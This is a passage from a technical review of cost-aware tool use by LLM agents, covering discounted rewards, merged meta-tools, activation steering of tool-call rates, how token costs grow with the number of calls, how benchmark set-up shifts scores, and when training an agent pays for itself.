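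They tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 PopQA questions with discounts from 0.10 to 0.65. Always retrieving gave the agent 57.8% accuracy but an average reward of 0.213, below the 0.226 from never retrieving. Letting the model reason and choose raised the reward to 0.283, and adding the estimates raised it to 0.293. The last gain is small, but the agent with estimates also responded more clearly to the discount, retrieving often when retrieval reduced the reward a little and seldom when it reduced the reward a lot.

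Results on a toy problem suggest that the untrained model can do the reasoning once it has the relevant probabilities. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the agent can either pick a box or pay to look inside one first. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when it was given each box's probability of holding the prize, compared with 23% when it wasn't.

Ding and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning on a programming task. The agent has to load a data file without knowing its separator, quotation mark or how many header rows to skip. It can accept a penalty to test one of these properties, or run its code on a guess. The file's name gives a hint, and the most likely option for each property is right about 67% of the time, so guessing all three this way is right about 30% of the time.

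The best strategy depends on how much each test and each code run reduces the final reward. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.9. If each code run multiplies it by 0.95, guessing first, and testing all three properties only if the guess fails, earns 0.75 on average, while testing all three first earns 0.69. If each code run multiplies the reward by 0.66 instead, testing first is better, earning 0.48 compared with 0.42 for guessing first.

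Reinforcement learning alone did not produce this behaviour. After GRPO training with the discounted reward, the agent ran at least one test before its first code run on every task, whatever the penalties for testing and running code. The agents given estimates sometimes ran code first, and did so less often as the penalty for running code rose relative to the penalty for testing. The estimates came from a very small network trained on the same training tasks to predict formats from file names.

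| Version | Tests | Code runs | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8 | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with estimates | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7 | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning, with estimates | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1 | 0.268 |

The trained agent missed the best strategy, but training still raised the reward by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for the estimates. The agent learned to skip some tests, though never all of them. Combining training with the estimates raised the reward by almost exactly the sum of the two gains, so they seem to complement each other. The comparison covers one small model and one task. Ding and colleagues didn't train an agent for the PopQA test, where the agent's own memory determines whether retrieval is worthwhile.

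### Merging common sequences into one tool

Some tool calls always follow one another, and an agent wastes time and tokens deciding on each one separately. Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, look for such sequences in records of past runs and turn each into a single tool, in effect a short fixed pipeline that the agent can choose to call.

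They first combine the records into a graph of states and tool calls. A person who knows the tools writes rules for which states to treat as the same, for instance when the order in which an agent reads two documents doesn't matter. The program then starts from a frequently used pair of steps and keeps adding the next step as long as more than half of the runs that reach that point take it. Suppose 80 runs look up an employee and then fetch a document. If 50 of them go on to email it, the merged tool includes the email, but if only 30 do, the tool ends with fetching the document.

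In AppWorld, the set of digital chores that Lamb and colleagues also used, this produced five merged tools, each of which looks up a password and logs in to one app. In VisualWebArena, which tests agents on websites, it produced two merged tools per site, such as one that types a query and starts the search.

| Test and model | Change in model calls | Change in cost | Tasks solved before and after |
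|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5.1 | −5.6% | −5.7% | 20.9% → 21.5% |
| VisualWebArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −10.2% | −10.2% | 25.0% → 29.2% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.1 | −11.9% | −15.0% | 69.6% → 73.2% |
| AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −7.6% | −4.2% | 89.3% → 85.7% |

The savings are modest, but they require no change to the model. The effect on success is less certain. On 168 AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.1 solved six more and Claude six fewer. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute Claude's loss to chance, which could equally explain GPT-5.1's gain. They also found the sequences in runs of the same benchmarks they used for testing, although logging in would surely be common in new tasks too.

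Merged tools can also lead an agent to make unnecessary calls. When given merged tools, GPT-OSS-120B made 19% more model calls on VisualWebArena's Reddit tasks and 4% more on AppWorld, apparently because it didn't keep track of what it had already done and called the tools again. It still solved slightly more tasks on both.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Developers who can access a model's internals can adjust how readily it calls tools without changing its weights or prompt. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* by adding a fixed vector to one layer's activations. Shi and colleagues used a similar intervention to correct small models' bias toward calling tools.

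1. They give the model a few thousand questions and measure how likely it is to begin each response with the marker that opens a tool call.
2. They average the layer's activity over the questions with the highest probabilities, do the same for those with the lowest, and subtract. The difference is a direction $v$.
3. While the model runs, they add a multiple of that direction to the layer's activity $h$:

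$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes calls more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. In Qwen3-4B, setting $\alpha$ to 2 raised the call rate from 7% to 82%. Setting it to −2 cut the rate to zero in all five models tested, including one that had called tools on 83% of questions. The direction also worked on six tools, such as email and weather, that Chen and colleagues had left out when they computed it.

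On 200 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. At that rate, the agent behaves much like a pipeline that always searches once. In Ding and colleagues' test on the same dataset, always retrieving raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8%. A test on subjects of all levels of popularity gives better evidence that the steered agent searches selectively, because the added calls were mostly for questions about obscure subjects. The model is less likely to know those answers, though popularity is only a rough guide to what it knows.

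Steering changes how readily a model calls tools in general, but doesn't improve its queries or its use of the results. Strong steering produced badly formed calls in some models, and models that reason before acting had to skip their reasoning for the method to work. Researchers also don't fully understand what the steering direction represents. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) took pairs of similar requests, only one of which triggered a call, and copied one layer's activity from that request into the other. This produced a call on every test prompt, which supports the idea that a single internal state controls the decision. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), however, a steering direction suppressed calls even though activity at tool-calling steps didn't consistently line up with it, so the direction isn't a simple measure of the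 intention to call.

### Pipelines and trained policies, point by point

**Adaptation to each question** is the difference researchers have measured most. In the HotpotQA test, adding a second search to the pipeline raised F1 by less than a point and nearly doubled the running time, because the pipeline ran it on every question, even those that didn't need it. Search-R1 scored well above a one-search pipeline. But training doesn't guarantee adaptation. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 also searched on every question, and Ding and colleagues' trained agent always tested first. A pipeline with a good check can adapt more than either agent, at least in its choice of model.

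**Predictability.** A developer knows in advance how many calls a simple pipeline will make. A pipeline that passes hard tasks to a larger model is less predictable, but a cutoff sets a firm maximum for any agent. It's less clear whether pipelines also produce more consistent results than trained agents do, because none of these experiments ran both repeatedly on the same tasks. Prompted agents can be inconsistent. On the retail tasks with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 59.0% of attempts but solved only 26.3% of tasks in all four attempts. Budget Tracker raised the share of tasks solved in all four attempts to 36.0%.

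**Ease of audit.** The argument for pipelines is that a developer can read the rule that sent a task to a larger model, whereas a trained agent's rule lies in billions of weights. Liu, Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument for their controller, which can record the score behind every decision. That record would show that high uncertainty led to an extra search, but not whether the uncertainty was justified, and their correlations suggest it often wasn't. None of these studies measured whether auditors find faults faster in one kind of system than in the other.

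Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that a learned policy needs retraining when prices change, while an operator can adjust a weight in their formula. An agent trained with one fixed penalty does need retraining, but CARE-PO's effort settings and AnySearch's call limits let users change how much an agent spends without it. Orchestrator-8B's prompt includes prices, but its test with new prices changed them too little to show whether it responds to price changes.

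New tools can cause problems for both trained agents and fixed pipelines or prompts. Toloka's *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use* describes a small agent that gained 6 to 11 points on airline and retail tasks after imitation and reinforcement learning. It got worse on telecom tasks, where it tried to use tools that belonged to the customer, a habit it had learned from its training scenarios. Pipelines and prompts also need retesting after a change, as GPT-OSS's extra calls show. Nambiar's instructions are tailored to particular models, so replacing a model could mean rewriting them. None of these sources compares the hours of work involved.

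Reinforcement learning requires tasks that a program or another model can score. A developer can write a pipeline without such tasks, and Chen and colleagues needed no answers to find their steering direction. But tuning a pipeline well requires some way to recognize success. Nambiar's method depends on having one, and Ding and colleagues needed known answers to correct the model's confidence. Workloft had detailed records of 20 jobs but no scored runs of the cheaper model on their hard steps, so it couldn't tell whether its cautious rule was giving up savings unnecessarily.

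## Comparing the systems on cost, reliability and the price of training

Trained agents are hard to compare with one another because their developers count different things as cost.

| System | What counts as cost | How cost enters training | Can users change the trade-off afterwards? | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | nothing | a limit of four actions, no penalty | no | Wikipedia questions |
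| OTC-PO | calls, relative to the fewest that worked | multiplies the reward for a right answer | no | Wikipedia questions, mathematics |
| Metis | calls | separate comparison among right answers | no | images, documents, visual mathematics |
| EAPO | calls above the fewest that worked | lowers the reward for right answers, mostly on easy questions | no | mathematics, multi-fact questions |
| CARE-PO | calls, repeats and missing evidence, relative to a fixed budget | multiplies the reward | two effort settings | GAIA, multi-fact questions |
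| AnySearch | share of the search limit used | bonus for right answers, plus the limit | a limit in the prompt | Wikipedia questions |
| Lamb and colleagues' agents | steps, calls or tokens | lower reward for exceeding the budget | a budget in the prompt | digital chores, a grid world |
| Orchestrator-8B | money and time | weighted sum for successes, 0 for failures | preferences in the prompt | expert and factual questions, customer service |
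| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | steps of the slowest helper | a limit, no penalty | swarm or single agent | web research, long documents |

Of these systems, only Orchestrator-8B includes monetary cost in its reward. In most of the others, a call that returns one line counts the same as a call that returns a long web page.

### Why call counts mislead

Because the model rereads all the earlier text at every step, its input grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each result has 1,000. An agent that makes three calls runs the model four times, on 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, for a total of 14,000. With ten calls, the total is 77,000. In general, with a prompt of $P$ tokens and $n$ results of $r$ tokens each, the model reads

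$$(n+1)P + r\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

input tokens, leaving out the text it writes itself. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

Caching weakens this effect. Suppose the provider stores the text and charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading it:

| | 3 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 14,000 | 77,000 | 1,377,000 |
| Equivalent at full price, with caching | 5,900 | 18,500 | 184,500 |

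The cost of input with caching roughly triples between three calls and ten, as does the number of calls, so the call count is a fair guide to that cost on short tasks. Between ten calls and fifty, the cost rises tenfold while the number of calls rises fivefold.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found this pattern in programming work. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Input made up most of the cost even with caching. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text cost the most in every phase of the work, although cached text has the lowest price per token. This cost rose steadily through a task, while sudden jumps in cost came from steps that brought in new text, such as opening a file or running tests.

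The token counts in *CARE-PO* show how far calls and tokens can diverge on shorter tasks. These are averages per GAIA question for the 9-billion-parameter model, before any caching:

| Agent | Calls | Tokens returned by tools | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.26 | 13,100 | 104,400 |
| OTC-PO | 5.01 | 8,900 | 53,200 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 4.44 | 8,110 | 45,300 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 3.42 | 6,540 | 34,600 |

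OTC-PO made 39% fewer calls than the untrained model and read 49% fewer input tokens, so the call count alone understates its saving. The tools' total output fell by only 32%, because each call returned more text (about 1,800 tokens instead of 1,600).

The model's price also affects how much a call matters. Sun and colleagues justify counting searches by noting that one half-cent search costs as much as generating 20,000 to 100,000 tokens with the small models they trained. For those models, search fees would make up most of the bill. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, half a cent pays for reading only about half a web page. With a model that expensive, shortening the results could save more than skipping a search.

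### When neither agent is both cheaper and more accurate

On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter CARE-PO agent at high effort is easy to compare with OTC-PO because it answered more questions correctly with fewer calls. It also beat DEPO, a method that learns from attempts collected in advance, which scored 34.7% with 7.54 calls. At low effort, the CARE-PO agent made fewer calls but was less accurate, so choosing between its two settings requires deciding how much accuracy each saved call is worth.

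A single combined score hides that rate. *CARE-PO* multiplies the success rate $S$ by the unused share of the call limit $L$, which is 20:

$$\text{score} = S\left(1 - \frac{n}{L}\right).$$

For small changes in the number of calls $n$, saving one call raises this score as much as adding $S/(L-n)$ percentage points to the success rate $S$, where $L$ is the call limit. At low effort, the 9-billion-parameter agent got 39.8% right with 3.42 calls, so with a limit of 20, one saved call is worth about 2.4 points (39.8 / (20 − 3.42)). For the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, which got 51.3% right with 10.66 calls, a saved call is worth 5.5 points. Raising the limit to 100 would cut the low-effort value to 0.4 points.

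These rates imply very different values for a right answer. If a call costs 3 cents, a rate of 2.4 points per call implies that a right answer is worth $1.25, while a rate of 0.4 points implies more than $7. Tool productivity, the number of right answers per call, has a rate of 11.6 points at the same operating point, which implies a value of 26 cents.

The choice of limit can even change which agent wins. On 2Wiki, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model got 75.8% right with 5.64 calls, and OTC-PO got 70.6% with 2.24. The combined score favours OTC-PO, by 0.627 to 0.544. With a limit of 100 in the formula, the same results favour the untrained model, by 0.715 to 0.690. (On GAIA the choice matters less. One of CARE-PO's two settings scores highest at every model size with limits of 20, 30, 50 and 100.)

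It's clearer to report the value of a right answer at which the two agents break even. On 2Wiki, OTC-PO saves 3.4 calls, or about 10 cents, and loses 5.2 points of accuracy. OTC-PO is the better choice if a right answer is worth less than about $1.96, and the untrained model is better if it's worth more. A user can apply that figure without knowing about call limits.

A developer can also divide tasks between two agents, and the mixture may beat a third agent that looks competitive. In Su and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B without tools averaged 19.8% over HLE and FRAMES at 2.6 cents per task, and no other agent in their main comparison was both cheaper and more accurate. Sending a random 60% of the tasks to Qwen3-8B and the rest to GPT-5, both without tools, would also cost 2.6 cents per task but would get about 26% right.

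Comparing agents at equal cost avoids the need to set an exchange rate between accuracy and cost. Su and colleagues ran each agent on HLE with limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 turns and plotted accuracy against cost. Orchestrator-8B was more accurate than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-235B at any given cost.

### How much the test set-up changes the result

Details that papers often leave out can change a score by more than the training does. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured this on BFCL, a widely used test of tool calling. Single-turn scores barely changed with the random seed, which controls the chance element in a model's output. In conversations of several turns, a small early difference can send the agent down another path, and scores varied more:

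| Change | Effect on the multi-turn score, in points |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | up to about 3 |
| Past messages in the model's own format instead of one block of text | 6 to 8 |
| Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the text | 2 to 5 |
| A few more instructions in the system prompt (Qwen3-4B) | 14.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the better prompt (Qwen3-4B) | 2.2 |

The better prompt raised Qwen3-4B from 22.7% to 37.2%, and training raised it further to 39.4%. Comparing the trained model with the untrained model under its original prompt would attribute all 16.7 points to training, although 14.5 of them came from the prompt. This matters for the systems here because Wang and colleagues changed both the agent's instructions and its reward when they trained OTC-PO.

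Training helped much more on a second test, ACEBench, where Liu and colleagues used the standard prompt. The score rose from 65.4% to 77.5%, but almost all of the gain came after they increased the training set from 2,600 examples to 6,000 and trained again. Their first trained model scored 66.0%.

Copies of the same baseline also differ in how often they search. On HotpotQA, AnySearch's 1.12 searches per question are 37% fewer than Sun and colleagues' own copy of Search-R1 makes, but would be 70% fewer than the copy that Wang and colleagues trained with PPO. A percentage reduction means little unless both agents ran under the same conditions.

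Cost also varies between runs with the same set-up. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the most expensive of four runs of a task cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a spread of 1.34 times for programming tasks with an identical description, and none of the descriptions it tested changed the spread.

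The two results may agree. If 1.34 is one standard deviation on a multiplicative scale, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. On that assumption, running two agents once each on 20 tasks leaves an uncertainty of about 9% in their relative cost, which is too large to detect a 5% saving. With 165 tasks, the number in the GAIA test, the uncertainty falls to about 3%.

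The extra spending seldom improves the result. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often. The models' estimates of their own token use were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

### Wasted computation in training

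In Liu and colleagues' training runs, up to 80% of the prompts produced groups of rollouts with identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Updating the model took three to five times as much computation as generating the rollouts, whereas in mathematics generation usually takes more. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the program splitting each multi-step attempt into many training examples, and to the short outputs in tool-calling tasks.

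They made two changes to reduce the waste. First, the program skips a prompt if every rollout earned full marks in the previous one or two passes through the data. A prompt that earned full marks on one pass had a more than 80% chance of doing so again on the next for most of the single-turn training, and a more than 90% chance for most of the multi-turn training. Second, the program still generates a full group of rollouts but updates the model on only some of those with the highest and lowest rewards. For example, it might use four right answers and four wrong ones from a group with eight of each.

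Together, these changes reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast in single-turn training and 2.6 times as fast in multi-turn training.

A developer who penalizes calls has to apply the skipping rule carefully. When every answer in a group is right but some took more calls than others, the group still contains evidence about which calls the agent can drop. A rule based only on correctness would discard that group, but Liu and colleagues' rule is based on rewards, so it would keep the group as long as the penalty leaves some answers with less than the full reward.

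### When training pays for itself

The break-even point is the cost of training divided by the saving per task. Sun and colleagues report that one AnySearch training run took 328 GPU-hours, which would cost $984 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. On HotpotQA with a limit of six, AnySearch made about 0.65 fewer searches per question than Search-R1. At half a cent per search, the saving is 0.32 cents per question, so training pays for itself after about 305,000 questions. If a search costs 3 cents once reading and waiting are included, the break-even point falls to about 51,000 questions.

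That calculation assumes the developer already has Search-R1, which took 320 GPU-hours to train. A developer who has neither agent would pay only $24 more to train AnySearch than Search-R1, and would recover the difference in about 7,400 questions if each search costs half a cent. Sun and colleagues also say that other methods need a separate agent for each limit, so training Search-R1 for five limits would take 1,600 GPU-hours. But a program can stop any search agent at a limit, so separate training is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough.

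GPU-hours are only part of the cost. Yan and colleagues trained Metis with three weights on economy, plus a version with none, and a developer would have to pay for all such trial runs. Tool fees can be even larger. If AnySearch made 512 attempts per update, as its batch size suggests, with about 1.2 searches each, its 500 updates involved roughly 300,000 searches. At half a cent each, they would have cost about $1,500, more than the GPU time. Sun and colleagues avoided search fees by using a local copy of Wikipedia.

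Training an orchestrator cheaply is harder because its tools include paid models. In Su and colleagues' tests, running the untrained Qwen3-8B with the full set of tools cost 27.6 cents per task. If each training attempt cost the same, one update on 16 tasks with eight attempts each would cost about $35.

The break-even point also depends heavily on which system Orchestrator-8B is compared with. If training it on its 16 GPUs took a week at $3 per GPU-hour, the cost would be $8,064, excluding tool fees. Orchestrator-8B saves 21 cents per task compared with GPT-5 using basic tools, so it would break even after 38,400 tasks. It saves only 3.4 cents per task compared with the prompted GPT-5 orchestrator in *SkillOrchestra*'s rerun on FRAMES, so it would need about 240,000 tasks to break even.

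Falling prices shorten the time available to recover the cost. At 100 tasks a day, 38,400 tasks take just over a year. If cheaper models halve the saving per task every six months, the total saving can never exceed about 0.72 years' worth at the initial rate (half a year divided by the natural logarithm of 2). At 100 tasks a day and an initial saving of 21 cents per task, that limit is about $5,500, so the developer never recovers the $8,064. At 200 tasks a day, the developer recovers it in about 11 months, compared with about six if the saving per task stayed constant.

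Savings can also grow when the available models change. When Su and colleagues replaced the models that the orchestrators could call, the saving from using Orchestrator-8B instead of GPT-5 as the orchestrator rose from 8.6 to 46.5 cents per task, because GPT-5's costs rose more than Orchestrator-8B's.

Switching to a more economical model may save more than training would. In Bai and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, which still achieved strong accuracy. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that all of them failed, so the gap seems to come from the models themselves rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Switching requires no training run, but a developer who has already paid for one may have to pay again, because CARE-PO's training, for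 example, produces adjustments that fit only the model it started from.
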